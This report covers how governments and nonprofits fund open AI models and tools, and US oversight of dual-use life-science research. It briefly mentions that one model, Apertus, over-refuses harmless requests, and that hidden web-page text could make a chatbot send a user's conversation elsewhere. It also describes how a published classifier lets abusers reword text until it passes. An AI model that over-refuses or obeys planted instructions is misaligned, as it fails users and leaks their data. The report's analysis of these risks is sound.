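South Korea, India and the United Kingdom also spend public money on open AI models, but much of it goes to companies and small teams of developers, whereas the EU funds large consortia. South Korea runs a contest, India subsidises computing for developers it selects, and the UK gives computing time to the winners of a hackathon. All three governments present the spending partly as a way to rely less on a few foreign companies.

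### South Korea's contest

South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT launched a contest in June 2025 to produce Korean foundation models, which are general-purpose models that others can adapt. The ministry wanted them to reach at least 95 per cent of the performance of the world's leading models, according to *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026). *A closer look at the Korean government's free AI service* (Yoon, 2026) puts the cost at 530 billion won, or about $400 million. Two public bodies, the National IT Industry Promotion Agency and the Telecommunications Technology Association, oversee the work.

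According to the law firm Shin & Kim's *Four elite teams' independent AI foundation models* (2026), the teams get chips, data, money to prepare more data, and the right to call themselves "K-AI" companies. In exchange, they face an evaluation every six months until 2027, and the ministry removes the weakest.

Five teams entered the contest, and in January 2026 the ministry eliminated two of them, led by Naver Cloud and NC AI, and kept LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage. LG came first with 90.2 points out of 100, against an average of 79.7, as The Korea Times reported in *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026). Independence mattered as well as points. The contest's rules did not recognise models that merely adapted a foreign one, and Digital Today's *'From scratch' debate shakes Korea's sovereign AI foundation model project* describes whether a team had built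 its model from scratch as the deciding factor in judging independence. The ministry then added a start-up, Motif Technologies, as a fourth team.

The three survivors put the weights of their first-round models on Hugging Face. SK Telecom's model, A.X K1, has 519 billion parameters, more than seven times as many as the larger Apertus model. The ministry's requirements for openness are less clear than its requirements for independence. The published scoring criteria for the second round do not list openness, though a plan to release weights could have earned points under "ripple effects and contribution plans".

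### Who won the second round, and why

The ministry announced the second result on 18 August 2026 without giving any team's scores. Critics objected to secrecy in a project that taxpayers fund, and two days later it named the leader in each category. It released everything on 27 August, after Motif asked for the details and the other teams agreed. Kim Hyun-ah (2026), in *Ministry of Science and ICT Releases Detailed Scores for Second Round*, gives these figures, with the maximum for each part in brackets:

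| Team and model | Global benchmark (25) | Korean benchmark (15) | Experts (35) | Start-up heads (15) | Public (10) | Total (100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom, A.X-K2 | 8.8 | 13.4 | 29.3 | 11.6 | 7.5 | 70.6 |
| Upstage, Solar Open 2 | 9.4 | 13.3 | 29.1 | 10.8 | 7.3 | 69.9 |
| LG AI Research, K-EXAONE 2.0 | 7.8 | 12.8 | 29.5 | 11.3 | 7.6 | 69.0 |
| Motif, Motif 3 | 11.9 | 12.7 | 27.1 | 8.4 | 5.7 | 65.8 |

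Motif had the best global benchmark score by some distance, and the ministry eliminated it.

The global benchmark is an index from the company Artificial Analysis. *Upset in the global AI benchmark evaluation* (Seo, 2026) lists its nine component tests, which cover office work, banking tasks, coding, science, long documents and factual accuracy, but not misuse.

The programme assessed safety through the Korean benchmark, which the National Information Society Agency runs. Two of the benchmark's eight areas are safety and "social safety". If all eight counted equally, these two would together be worth 3.75 points out of 100. The actual weights may differ, since Upstage had a slightly higher raw total than SK Telecom but a lower converted score.

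Safety results therefore counted, but they were very unlikely to change the outcome. Even with a perfect score on the entire Korean benchmark, Motif would have reached 68.1 points, 0.9 behind LG. If the areas were weighted equally, LG would have had to lose nearly all its marks in both safety areas to fall below Motif.

Without the two user panels, Motif would have come second, a tenth of a point behind Upstage. The panels consisted of 49 heads of AI start-ups and 185 members of the public, who tried the models through the teams' websites. Motif complained that people may favour a model from a famous name when they know who made it.

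This scoring also gives teams a reason to limit refusals. Training a model to refuse more could gain it about a point on safety, but could lose it more than that from the 25 points users award if they find the refusals irritating. Apertus 1.5, which refuses many harmless-looking requests, might have done badly under this scoring.

The expert panel had ten outside members, who scored technology, results, plans and wider effects. They also checked for a minimum standard of independence, which Money Today's *Government, after controversy over 'blind evaluation' of Independent AI Foundation Models* (2026) describes as having technical, policy and ethical dimensions. The ethical dimension may touch on safety, but neither Money Today nor Kim Hyun-ah explains what it covers or mentions a minimum standard for safety.

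### What Korea's safety institute can do

South Korea has had an AI Safety Institute since November 2024. Korea AISI's *AI Safety Assessment* lists hazards drawn from international discussions, including models that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons and models that could evade human oversight. The institute's director, Kim Myung-joo, told ZDNet Korea in an interview (*AI risks are only beginning*, 2026) that the institute had carried out the safety evaluation for the contest. The published scores do not include that evaluation, so it apparently did not affect the ranking.

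The director's institute supplies evidence that companies and the government use to decide whether to release a model or restrict some of its functions. He also said that the institute neither approves nor stops releases.

By August 2026 the institute had evaluated 42 Korean and foreign models, none of them before release, Money Today reported in *Can't verify safety before launch?* (2026). South Korea had no legal or institutional means for the government to receive and inspect a model before release. The ministry answered that few governments publish evaluations of commercial models, and did not say whether it would introduce testing before release. Copying the United States might not help much with open models, because the American plans under discussion that month might have excluded open-weight models.

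In November the director still listed access to unreleased models as a problem to solve through diplomacy and regulation. He said, in effect, that companies do not invite the institute in just because it wants to evaluate their models. This is a real obstacle with a foreign company's closed model, but a much smaller one with the contest, where the ministry supplies the chips and can drop a team every six months. A rule requiring each team to give the institute its model a few weeks before publication would not need a treaty.

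Outsiders have also had trouble learning what the institute found. Lee Na-yeon (2026), in *Safety institute moves towards publishing models' report cards*, reports that the institute's list of the 42 models gave names and types of test but no results. People in the industry suspected that the institute was reluctant to show how contest models compared with foreign ones. Its director has promised to publish as much as possible from now on, unless the company refuses. The first evaluation it published, in December 2025, was of a Kakao model that was not a contest entry. That model scored better on safety than two older foreign models, Llama 3.1 and Mistral 0.3 (MLex, *South Korea conducts first AI-model safety evaluation in bid to develop expertise*, 2025).

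The institute's position is also awkward because it is part of ETRI, a government research institute that belonged to NC AI's consortium until that team was eliminated. Its statement of purpose, Korea AISI's *Creating a Better Future with Safe and Trustworthy AI*, includes making Korean AI companies more competitive. Neither fact shows that the institute treated any team leniently, and the Swiss government laboratories that tested Apertus also had ties to the model's funder. But both facts make it more important that outsiders can read the results.

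### India: computing in return for a licence

India's cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a budget of 103.72 billion rupees, about $1.2 billion, according to Rediff's *50+ Firms Join Race For India AI* (2025). The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology runs the programme, which includes foundation models. Much of the support is subsidised computing. IndianStartupNews' *Indian govt receives 67 proposals for domestic AI foundational models* reports 18,693 chips from ten suppliers, up from the roughly 10,000 first planned.

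The call for proposals, which opened on 30 January 2025, was for large or small models trained on Indian data. Companies, researchers and nonprofit groups could all apply. According to the part of the text reproduced in the Indian newspaper Janmabhumi, proposals had to address problems in areas such as healthcare, farming and education, and the judges would consider the team's expertise and record. Applicants also had to "incorporate robust mechanisms for bias mitigation, fairness, and ethical AI principles".

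Of the quoted terms, that last requirement is the closest to a safety duty. It is much better suited to addressing a model's unfair treatment of some users than its use by a criminal to write malware. It doesn't specify what mechanism would count as robust or who would test it.

India's call sets loose terms on openness, and a company could presumably meet them with a closed model that only the government and paying customers may use. The developer keeps the intellectual property, and the government receives a perpetual licence for public use. Abhishek Singh, a senior official at the ministry, said the selected model "will be monetised", in Outlook Business' *Govt Will Have Full Autonomy To Use Models Backed By IndiaAI Mission*. Singh also said that applicants could build on existing open-source models if they convinced the experts, whereas South Korea insisted on independence from foreign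 models.

Some developers have promised more openness than that. On 26 April 2025 the mission chose the start-up Sarvam AI to build an open-source model with 120 billion parameters, mainly to improve public services (*IndiaAI Mission selects three new start-ups for building India's own foundation model*). The mission had received 506 proposals by the end of that month, and it chose a second group of developers in September. Sarvam, BharatGen and Gnani.ai made the first public launches in February 2026, according to IMPRI's *From Proposals to Products*.

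A model like Sarvam's needs two kinds of safety test. The first covers the public service, where a wrong answer about a benefit could cost someone money. The second covers the published weights, which people can use for unrelated purposes. The call's wording about fairness relates mainly to the first.

The mission could ask for both through its funding terms. It signs a formal agreement with each developer and pays in stages, in cash or computing credits, as the developer reaches milestones (IndiaAI's *Information Webinar on Call for Proposals for India's Foundation AI Models*). An evaluation could be one of those milestones. The mission may also later take shares in the companies. As a shareholder, the government might gain a say in release decisions, but it would also profit from a popular release.

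India's defence innovation scheme, iDEX, has written a stricter specification. *Design and Development of Sovereign Multi-Modal Foundation Model* calls for a model for the navy and lists guardrails, evaluation and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) among the required work. The navy will run the model itself, so it would suffer from any faults, whereas most of the people whom misuse of a ministry-funded open model could harm are not party to the funding agreement.

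### The UK: machine time for hackathon winners

The British offer is much smaller. On 10 June 2026 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology announced 160,000 chip-hours on the AI Research Resource, the country's public AI supercomputers, for the strongest projects from a hackathon it held with NVIDIA. The press release, *New backing for open-source AI builders, data centre design challenge* (2026), values the chip-hours at over £500,000.

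*Open Source AI Builder Pack* (Alford, 2026) sets out the terms. Each project gets 10,000 to 20,000 hours, so the total is enough for eight to sixteen projects. Teams must be building open-source AI tools in the UK, have a credible route to further development, and pass eligibility checks by UK Research and Innovation, the national research funder. Teams that put public benefit first get preference. Some will get mentoring from the government's in-house AI team, along with a share of £10,000 from Mozilla's charitable foundation.

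The winners are making applications rather than new foundation models. One helps Londoners find a library or a public toilet, and another finds hospital patients who have been lost between waiting lists and drafts letters to them. The allowance is also too small to train a large model. At the speed assumed for the invented ministry's chips, 20,000 hours gives about 2.9 × 10²² operations, roughly a twentieth of what Prelude took.

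Neither the press release nor Alford's page mentions a safety test, a review before release or any role for the AI Security Institute, though the application form or the supercomputers' terms of use may include such provisions. The department that made the offer could easily involve the institute, which is part of it, but the institute's specialists in weapons and cyberattacks would probably be wasted on a library finder. The patient tool could do harm by leaking records or producing a wrong letter, and the health service is better placed to check for those problems.

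The case for involving the institute is stronger for bigger allocations on the same machines. A separate *AI open access call*, now closed, offered time for fields that include engineering biology. Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) reports that start-ups seeking support from the government's Sovereign AI Fund asked for more than 67 million chip-hours in three months, over 400 times the open-source offer. Some of these start-ups want to build frontier models or cybersecurity tools.

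### Independence and the cost of waiting

Governments that want national independence have a reason to publish models quickly. A domestic model reduces dependence on foreign suppliers only if people use it, and they are more likely to use one that is free, adaptable and up to date. Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, made a historical case for openness when he announced the computing offer: "Britain has always chosen to open up new technologies, not close them down."

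The pressure is greatest in South Korea, where the ministry raises its targets every six months to keep up with foreign models. A team that spent a month on a safety evaluation would lose a sixth of its development time, and the scoring would not compensate for it. Officials already worry that the contest is too slow. When they announced the August result, they said frontier models were changing too rapidly and that the country should discuss building a top-tier model of its own (Money Today, *National Representative AI Second Selection*, 2026).

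By October the government planned to invest 4.7 trillion won (about $3.5 billion) in a separate project to compete with the leading Chinese open-source models, according to *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026). Most of the money is for 10,000 NVIDIA chips, and the companies must match the state's investment. The project is due to start in March 2027, a month after the existing contest is due to choose its two finalists, according to *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee Gyu-lee, 2026). If the project succeeds and the companies publish the weights, South Korea will no longer be able to argue that stronger open models are already available to attackers.

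A government that wants its hospitals and offices to rely on a domestic model also has a strong interest in knowing how the model fails. Kim Myung-joo points out that the same model can give safer answers in English than in Korean, or the reverse, so a good result in a foreign test is weak evidence that it is safe in Korean. He has asked the government for a sealed-off facility where Korean companies can test their models without endangering other systems. But he also insists that domestic evaluation must not become one more burden on companies, and he hopes other countries will accept Korean results so that companies need not repeat the tests.

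The contest's critics have mostly focused on issues other than safety. *How should the third evaluation work?* (Seo, 2026) collects proposals from four academics and a company executive. Lee Seung-hyun of Gachon University warned that if a foreign index had too much weight, teams would spend the national budget on climbing a foreign leaderboard. He suggested using the index as a pass mark or limiting it to 20 or 30 per cent of the score. Others wanted clearer measures of usability and more help for eliminated teams. One mentioned security among Korean users' needs, but none of the five asked for safety to carry more weight.

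Lee's idea of a pass mark would suit safety better than general ability. Under the present scoring, a team can make up for a poor safety result with better coding, whereas failing the independence standard disqualifies it regardless of its other scores. The ministry could treat a dangerous result the same way. However, it sets the criteria for each round in consultation with the competing teams, which have little reason to agree to a test that could keep their model off the market.

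## Current AI and ROOST: pooled funds for open tools and applications

A published model is of little use to most people until someone builds an application around it. Two nonprofits that launched around the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025 work on this later stage. Current AI funds open datasets, tools and applications, and ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools) maintains free software for dealing with online abuse. Both rely on several backers, as the vaccine fund CEPI does.

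### Current AI's money

Current AI began with about $400 million from the French government, foundations and companies. Kahn (2025) called this an initial endowment in *France, tech companies and philanthropies back $400 million foundation*. Lomas described the money as pledges in *Google-backed public interest AI partnership launches with $400M+ for open ecosystem building*. Pledged money may take years to arrive.

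The total has grown little since. Stanciuc (2026), in *Current AI is building a public alternative to Big Tech AI*, put commitments at just over $400 million in July 2026, including €100 million from France. The target is $2.5 billion over five years. The MacArthur Foundation, a founding funder, describes that as the total, so Current AI had about 16 per cent of it after 28 per cent of the time. (Lomas reported it as $2.5 billion on top of the first $400 million, which would leave the fund further behind.)

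Payments are much smaller than either figure. Stanciuc wrote in July that Current AI had only just started spending. Its first four grantees reportedly received $3.2 million, or 0.8 per cent of commitments, but that figure is second-hand and probably out of date.

### Who controls the fund

Kahn lists Google and Salesforce as "core partners" and Hugging Face, Instacart and the start-up Sakana AI as supporters. The main charitable backers are the AI Collaborative, which is part of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar's philanthropy, and the MacArthur, McGovern and Ford foundations. Eight countries besides France gave support, including Germany, Switzerland, Kenya and Chile, though Kahn doesn't report how much, if anything, they are paying.

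Martin Tisné, whom Current AI (2025) names as its founder, also had ties to two of the fund's main backers. He was France's envoy for public-interest AI at the summit and chief executive of the AI Collaborative. An interim committee followed, and in July 2025 Current AI was looking for its first chief executive. It chose Ayah Bdeir, who had run Mozilla's AI strategy.

"They're not investors, they're funders," Bdeir said of the backers, according to Stanciuc. Funders don't expect a financial return, but they can still have a board seat, a veto or a right to attach conditions. Google's position is delicate either way, because it is helping to pay for a public alternative to products it sells. Kahn's article and MacArthur's statement describe Current AI's aims and backers, but not its exact legal form, how its board makes decisions or what rights its funders have.

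### What it asks of grantees

MacArthur lists data, openness and accountability as the three areas for funding. Accountability covers transparency, auditing and public oversight. Current AI therefore plans to pay some organisations to audit AI systems, but neither MacArthur nor Kahn mentions requiring every grantee to have its own work audited. Neither mentions requiring a misuse review, a security standard or an evaluation before release, though the grant agreements may include any of these requirements, including audits.

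At the launch, Tisné told Kahn that smaller models built for particular uses were easier to deploy safely, because developers could more easily make sure they didn't amplify bias or discriminate. He also wanted governments to open up valuable datasets in a secure way that preserves privacy. These concerns are reasonable for a fund that may pay for medical data, but they are about accidental harm to the people who use a system or appear in its data. A small model can still be dangerous if it is trained for a hazardous field.

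Openness comes closest to a firm requirement because it is the fund's purpose. As with NSF's award to Ai2, this could make it awkward for a grantee to withhold a tool for safety reasons.

### Alpha Chat

Current AI's chatbot, Alpha Chat, is better evidence of how the organization works in practice than its launch statements are. Alpha Chat is part of AI Potluck, a project to assemble an easy-to-use AI product entirely from open-source components, according to the project's *AI built and owned by the public*. Current AI gave the project twelve months, and contributors built Alpha Chat in the first seven weeks.

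Alpha Chat runs on Apertus. According to EPFL's *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI’s new chatbot*, Current AI chose the model after an independent evaluation of open-weight models on four criteria: the integrity of their origins, openness, governance and multilingual ability. Resistance to misuse is not among them, though an evaluator might have considered the Swiss release procedure under governance.

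Most of the safeguards EPFL describes protect users from the chatbot. Alpha Chat doesn't present itself as a person or encourage people to keep chatting for as long as possible. It shows users how much time and energy they have spent, and lets them delete all their data with one click. Another view shows each software tool as the chatbot uses it, which could help users notice when something has gone wrong.

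These features do little to stop a user who wants to cause harm. The operators of a hosted chatbot can look for patterns of abuse, but they may lose the evidence they need if a user can erase everything with one click. They could keep a short security log, but would then have to explain that deleting "all data" does not delete the log.

EPFL mentions no safety test of Alpha Chat before its launch. The Swiss team's tests of Apertus are useful, but they covered only the model, and a chatbot adds tools, stored conversations and its own instructions. A web page might contain hidden text telling the chatbot to send a user's conversation elsewhere, and a refusal test on the model alone wouldn't show whether the attack would succeed. A separate study of AI agents, summarised by EPFL, found that the biggest risks may come from carefully planned conversations rather than single malicious prompts.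 Tests of Alpha Chat should therefore include long conversations in which it has access to its tools.

Choosing a multilingual model makes testing more important. Stanciuc illustrates Current AI's goal with the example of a farmer in rural India who speaks no English and photographs a dying plant. The Swiss team's manual tests covered only European languages, and Apertus was already weaker in Serbian and against harmful requests that used images. The existing tests provide the least evidence about how safely Alpha Chat would work for people like the farmer, who stand to gain the most from it.

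EPFL says that Current AI and its project partners develop and operate Alpha Chat, and that EPFL doesn't manage the chatbot's deployment or user data. If the indemnity in the use policy for the first version of Apertus also applies to Alpha Chat, Current AI could have to pay for a successful claim against EPFL. But the term "project partners" is vague, and an injured user would have to find out which organization was running the service.

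EPFL calls Alpha Chat an experimental prototype, so it is reasonable to expect faults. It is also changing quickly, and AI Potluck's *Make AI Yours* had introduced version 0.2 by late October 2026. A safety test of the first version would then have needed repeating, at least for any new tools.

### How ROOST's software works

ROOST started with $28 million and a coalition of industry, open-source and civil-society partners, according to François in *Launching ROOST*. Platformer's *An overdue idea for making the internet safer* reports that internet platforms had been laying off safety staff since 2023, and that smaller companies often couldn't afford to build good moderation systems. Some large platforms support ROOST and so help pay for tools that their smaller competitors can use for free.

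ROOST (2025) announced its two main tools, Osprey and Coop, in July 2025. Osprey finds suspicious activity, and Coop organises the cases that people need to review. The chat company Discord built and donated Osprey, and ROOST acquired the technology behind Coop from a company called Cove.

Osprey is a rules engine. A platform sends it a record of each event, such as a new account or a message, and Osprey checks the record against rules the platform's staff have written. For example, staff at a small social network dealing with spam might write a rule that looks for accounts less than an hour old that have sent the same link to more than 30 strangers. When an account meets both conditions, Osprey can label it and signal the network to pause its messages. Staff can then look for other accounts that sent the link. Doubtful cases can go to Coop, where a moderator reads the messages and decides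 what to do.

The network has to choose the numbers itself, because ROOST supplies the software but doesn't decide what counts as abuse. If the network lowers 30 to 5, it will catch more spammers, but also a new member inviting friends to a party. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, points out in *ROOST Reminds Us Why Open Source Tools Matter* that each platform keeps control of its own policies.

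ROOST develops the tools largely in public. Anyone can read the code and roadmap, and ROOST's *Coop 1.0* invites people to working-group meetings every two weeks. ROOST got its first board of directors in December 2025 and released Osprey 1.0 the following month, according to the dates of its posts. It has also promised to keep versions without AI features available for organisations that prefer them. A platform can therefore inspect an update before installing it, and can refuse it. Attending the meetings doesn't let outsiders block a release, though.

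ROOST's *Safety for Everyone* reports that Bluesky, Discord and Matrix were using Osprey by 2026. The freedom that attracts these platforms also makes Osprey dual-use. A rule that finds coordinated spam has much the same structure as one that finds people organising a protest, and an authoritarian government could run Osprey on its own machines. A licence with use restrictions like BLOOM's might forbid this, but it would hardly deter a government that already censors its citizens. Osprey probably adds the most risk in smaller states, since large ones can afford to build their own systems.

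### Does publishing a detection tool help people evade it?

Whether open code helps spammers evade detection depends on what the developer publishes. Osprey's code shows how the engine applies a rule, but each platform can keep its own rules private. A spammer who reads all the code still doesn't know whether a platform with private rules sets its limit at 30 messages or 5. Cryptographers similarly assume, when designing a system, that an opponent knows everything except the key.

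The comparison has limits, because a spammer can learn a rule by trial and error. On a live platform, the spammer risks losing an account or alerting a moderator with each attempt. Platforms can also change their rules, so what a spammer learns may not be useful for long.

Publishing a trained detector is riskier. If people can download a classifier that recognises harmful text, they can run it privately and reword a message as many times as they like until it passes, and no platform will see the failed attempts. Platforms can reduce the problem by retraining their own copies on private examples and combining several kinds of evidence, rather than relying entirely on the published version.

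Publishing a detector still lets outsiders find its errors, including when it wrongly flags the ordinary speech of particular groups. It also gives small platforms a tool they could not have built, and many of them would otherwise have very little detection. On balance, it seems sensible to publish engines and review software freely, keep current rules private, and decide about each trained detector separately.

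### Canadian support for tools that run any model

In September 2026 Mozilla, maker of the Firefox browser, and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, announced a project to help organisations run open models on their own machines. The Canadian government supports the project, but the amount of public money involved is unclear. Mozilla's announcement describes an initial investment of $5 million, apparently Mozilla's own, and another $1 million from the hardware company Hypertec.

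The project consists of an open standard for connecting the components of an AI system, so that a user can replace any of them, and a working version that people can install. Mozilla gives the example of a small manufacturer whose staff could search old manuals, draft reports and write code without sending company data to an outside supplier. Mozilla found that 79 per cent of developers who add AI features use open models, but only 53 per cent of teams get as far as a working product. Problems with cost, security, integration and maintenance stop the rest.

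Mila and Mozilla are building access control into the package, but users will choose which model to run and which controls to apply. Testing one model before launch therefore isn't enough to determine whether the whole system is safe. A hospital might install a carefully tested model, while another user installs one whose refusals have been removed by a third party.

Mozilla argues that open models are easy to get, but that most organisations lack the engineers to turn one into a reliable system. Some criminals lack them too, so a package that removes the need to hire an engineer could help a fraud gang as well as a charity. The extra risk is probably small today, since simple programs for running open models already exist. It could grow as the package adds tools that let a model act on other systems.

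Mila and Mozilla could reduce the risk through the default settings, because many users never change them. The installer could recommend models with published safety results, limit what a model may do without a person's approval, and warn when a model comes from an unknown source. Skilled attackers would quickly remove these limits, so the defaults would mainly protect honest users from their own mistakes, which is still very useful in a hospital or a town hall.

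### Flaws in the tools themselves

An open tool can also endanger the people who rely on it. A flaw in Coop might expose reports of abuse, and one in the Canadian package might expose a company's files. Ordinary software is fairly easy to fix after release, unlike a model's weights, but the developer of a self-hosted tool can't install the fix on other people's machines. Publishing the fix also shows attackers where the flaw was, so anyone who updates late is in more danger than before.

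Attackers may also try to get harmful code into the tool. In 2024 an engineer discovered a backdoor in XZ Utils, a widely used compression program, added by a contributor who had spent about two years earning the maintainer's trust. Paying for more than one maintainer would make this kind of attack harder, so a grant for routine upkeep can be a safety measure even if it isn't labeled as one.

### Audits at the Open Technology Fund

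The Open Technology Fund (OTF), an older American nonprofit, supports software that protects privacy or gets around censorship. A flaw in such software can lead to a user's arrest. OTF's money comes mainly from the US Congress through the US Agency for Global Media, so its funding is less varied than Current AI's. It has supported the anonymity network Tor and, in its early years, the encrypted messenger Signal.

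Congress has made independent security audits a condition of funding. Its 2021 appropriations act, for instance, let internet-freedom money support open-source technologies only if they underwent comprehensive security audits. OTF's Red Team Lab pays outside specialists to examine software, so small projects can get an audit without having to find the money themselves.

The published results show why these audits are useful. In 2021 the security company Radically Open Security tested OnionShare, a program for sharing files and chatting over Tor, with money from the lab. The company found that someone in a chat could send messages that appeared to come from another participant, which might be disastrous for a journalist talking to a source. The developers disclosed the flaw and released a corrected version. In 2023 OTF paid another company, Trail of Bits, to audit PyPI, the main download site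 for software written in Python. The auditors reported 29 issues and rated none of them high severity.

Such audits examine one version of a tool for a limited time, so a good result becomes less relevant as the code changes. They also focus on whether the tool protects its users and don't estimate how much it helps criminals, some of whom use Tor. An audit of Alpha Chat could find a leak of private conversations without showing whether Apertus gives dangerous advice, so Current AI would need to test for both.

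OTF's arrangement also depends on steady funding. In March 2025 the US Agency for Global Media moved to end OTF's grant, and OTF sued to keep it. Current AI has more varied backers and could copy the arrangement at little cost. One per cent of its initial $400 million would pay for 80 audits, assuming each costs $50,000.

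## US life-science funding: review before the grant and before publication

Biologists had to decide whether to publish dangerous results well before AI developers did. The US federal government funds much of the research in biology, mostly through the National Institutes of Health (NIH), so its funding terms apply to most university laboratories. The government has rewritten those terms several times since 2012, most recently in July 2026. The first version followed a dispute over two papers on bird flu.

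### The H5N1 papers

H5N1 influenza had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread from person to person. In 2011 two teams with NIH funding, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, each produced a version that spread between ferrets, which catch and pass on flu much as people do. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

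The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, to read both manuscripts. In December 2011 the board recommended publishing the general conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. This advice was not binding, and the government could only ask the journals to follow it. Both journals delayed publication during the debate.

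Partial publication would have withheld details that scientists who monitor flu outbreaks had good reason to see. Somebody would therefore have had to decide who qualified for the full text, send it to them and stop them from passing it on. No system for this existed, and officials could not set one up quickly. In February 2012, participants at a World Health Organization meeting favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay.

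The board met again at the end of March to consider revised manuscripts and new evidence, some of it confidential. This time it supported full publication, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. The majority thought that the revised papers would not immediately help anyone misuse the work, and that the details could help monitor the virus in nature. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

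This was a decision about whether to release knowledge, much like a decision about whether to release a finished AI model. The board reviewed the work after the experiments were over and Fouchier had described his results at a conference, so it had little left to protect. The Dutch government had stronger legal control than the American funder because it required Fouchier to get an export licence before sending his revised paper abroad. It granted the licence in April.

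According to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, these publications prompted the American rules that followed. The first, *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research* (2012), came in the same week as the board's reversal. It set up regular reviews of federally funded work with certain dangerous pathogens and toxins, so that officials could identify similar projects before researchers wrote them up. In 2014 the White House paused funding for some experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses, and in 2017 it replaced the pause with a special review by the health department.

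### The 2024 policy, step by step

The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) merged these earlier rules. It is no longer in force, but it describes in unusual detail how a funder can build a misuse review into a grant.

The policy sorted risky work into two categories. Category 1 covered research with listed agents and toxins if experts could reasonably expect it to have one of nine effects, such as making a pathogen spread more easily or resist treatment, and if its results could be seriously misused with little or no modification. Category 2 covered work likely to make a pathogen that could cause a pandemic more transmissible, more harmful or better at evading immunity in people, and work that used or recreated an extinct pathogen of this kind. A project that met both definitions went into Category 2, which had the stricter review.

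The researcher assessed the work first and reported any possible match in the grant application. The agency then judged the proposal's scientific merit. It asked the university for a full risk review only if it was considering funding the work, which avoided risk reviews of proposals that had no chance.

At the university, a committee of at least five people checked the researcher's assessment. The committee needed expertise in biosafety, and members had to recuse themselves if they worked on the project or had a direct financial interest in it. If the committee confirmed that the work was in scope, it weighed the benefits against the risks and drafted a risk-mitigation plan with the researcher. The university had 90 days to send the plan to the agency.

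For Category 1, the agency decided whether the benefits justified the risks. For Category 2, a department-wide committee advised the agency, and officials on the committee could not report directly to the head of the office that might fund the work. The committee had to be satisfied that no safer method would answer the question equally well and that the laboratory could respond to an accident or a security breach. A senior official made the final decision, and for Category 2 that official was at assistant-secretary level. Agencies aimed to finish within 90 days of receiving the plan, and the researcher could not begin the flagged experiments until the agency approved the plan.

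After the award, researchers reported once a year on Category 1 work and twice a year on Category 2 work, and the university committee reviewed the plan at least once a year. If an ordinary project unexpectedly moved into either category, the researcher had to stop work and then start the review.

The plan also gave the funder some control over publication, because it could include measures on communicating results and researchers had to follow what the agency approved. The policy covered communication throughout a project, since scientists share findings in talks and conversations long before a paper appears. It did not require researchers to get the agency's approval for every manuscript. If a university committee thought the only safe course was not to do the work or not to communicate it, the policy suggested asking the agency for advice.

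An agency could suspend, limit or end funding for a researcher or university that broke the rules, and could refuse future grants. The penalty could extend to other life-science research at the same university, so colleagues with no part in the project had a reason to care whether it complied.

The policy's binding rules did not cover computer models. In voluntary guidance, the policy encouraged universities to review AI and other computational work that could directly enable the design of a dangerous pathogen, and to plan how to share the results and data responsibly.

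### The 2025 order

Universities had a year to prepare for the 2024 policy, which was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May President Trump signed Executive Order 14292. It required the White House science office to revise or replace the policy within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The order also required agencies to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function" research, broadly experiments that make a biological agent more dangerous, and to suspend projects that might qualify.

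On 18 June 2025, NIH gave universities twelve days, until 30 June, to check all their NIH-funded projects and report any that qualified (Elliott 2025). By September, the order's deadlines for a replacement policy had passed without one (Reason 2025), and the White House approved the policy only on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. Universities had spent a year preparing for one set of rules, then waited more than a year for another with some of their projects suspended.

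### The July 2026 policy

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaces the 2024 policy and the rules from 2012, 2014 and 2017. Its main change is an outright ban on federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. The definition of this research lists seven outcomes, similar to those in the earlier policy, and applies where the work "could result in significant negative societal consequences". A second ban covers life-science research in countries the government considers a concern, or abroad with institutions or people on its lists.

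| | May 2024 policy | July 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Most dangerous experiments | Fundable if benefits justify risks | No federal funding |
| Agents covered | Listed agents, plus potential pandemic pathogens | Any harmful biological agent |
| First assessment | Researcher | Researcher, who must attest to it in writing |
| Government review | Funding agency or its department | A single body for all agencies |
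| Unexpected dangerous result | Stop and notify the agency | Stop and notify the agency within 24 hours |
| Loss of future funding | No set period | Up to five years |
| Purely computational work | Voluntary review | Not prohibited, unless it involves a listed foreign entity |

"Potential" dangerous gain-of-function research is work that might meet the definition but probably doesn't. The government may fund it after the new review body examines the plan and makes a recommendation. The body must include specialists in fields from microbiology to law enforcement, and its members must confirm they have no conflicts of interest. The funding agencies set up the body and some of its members will be officials, though the government calls it an independent third party.

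The new policy also makes false statements riskier. Grant agreements must state that compliance is material to the government's decision to pay. This wording comes from the False Claims Act, under which someone who knowingly obtains federal money with a false statement can owe three times the government's loss. A university official must certify each application, and the review body may, but need not, audit up to a quarter of the attestations in which researchers report no concern.

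The rules on publication are less strict. A mitigation plan may require the researcher to contact the publisher before submitting a manuscript, or to limit how information is shared. If a journal asks for details of risky work, the researchers must describe their precautions and the status of the university's review. The policy encourages journals to set their own procedures for such papers but doesn't give the review body a veto over a finished one. The government now puts most of its effort into stopping risky experiments, which makes sense after H5N1, but this leaves fewer procedures for handling a project that looks harmless and produces a dangerous result.

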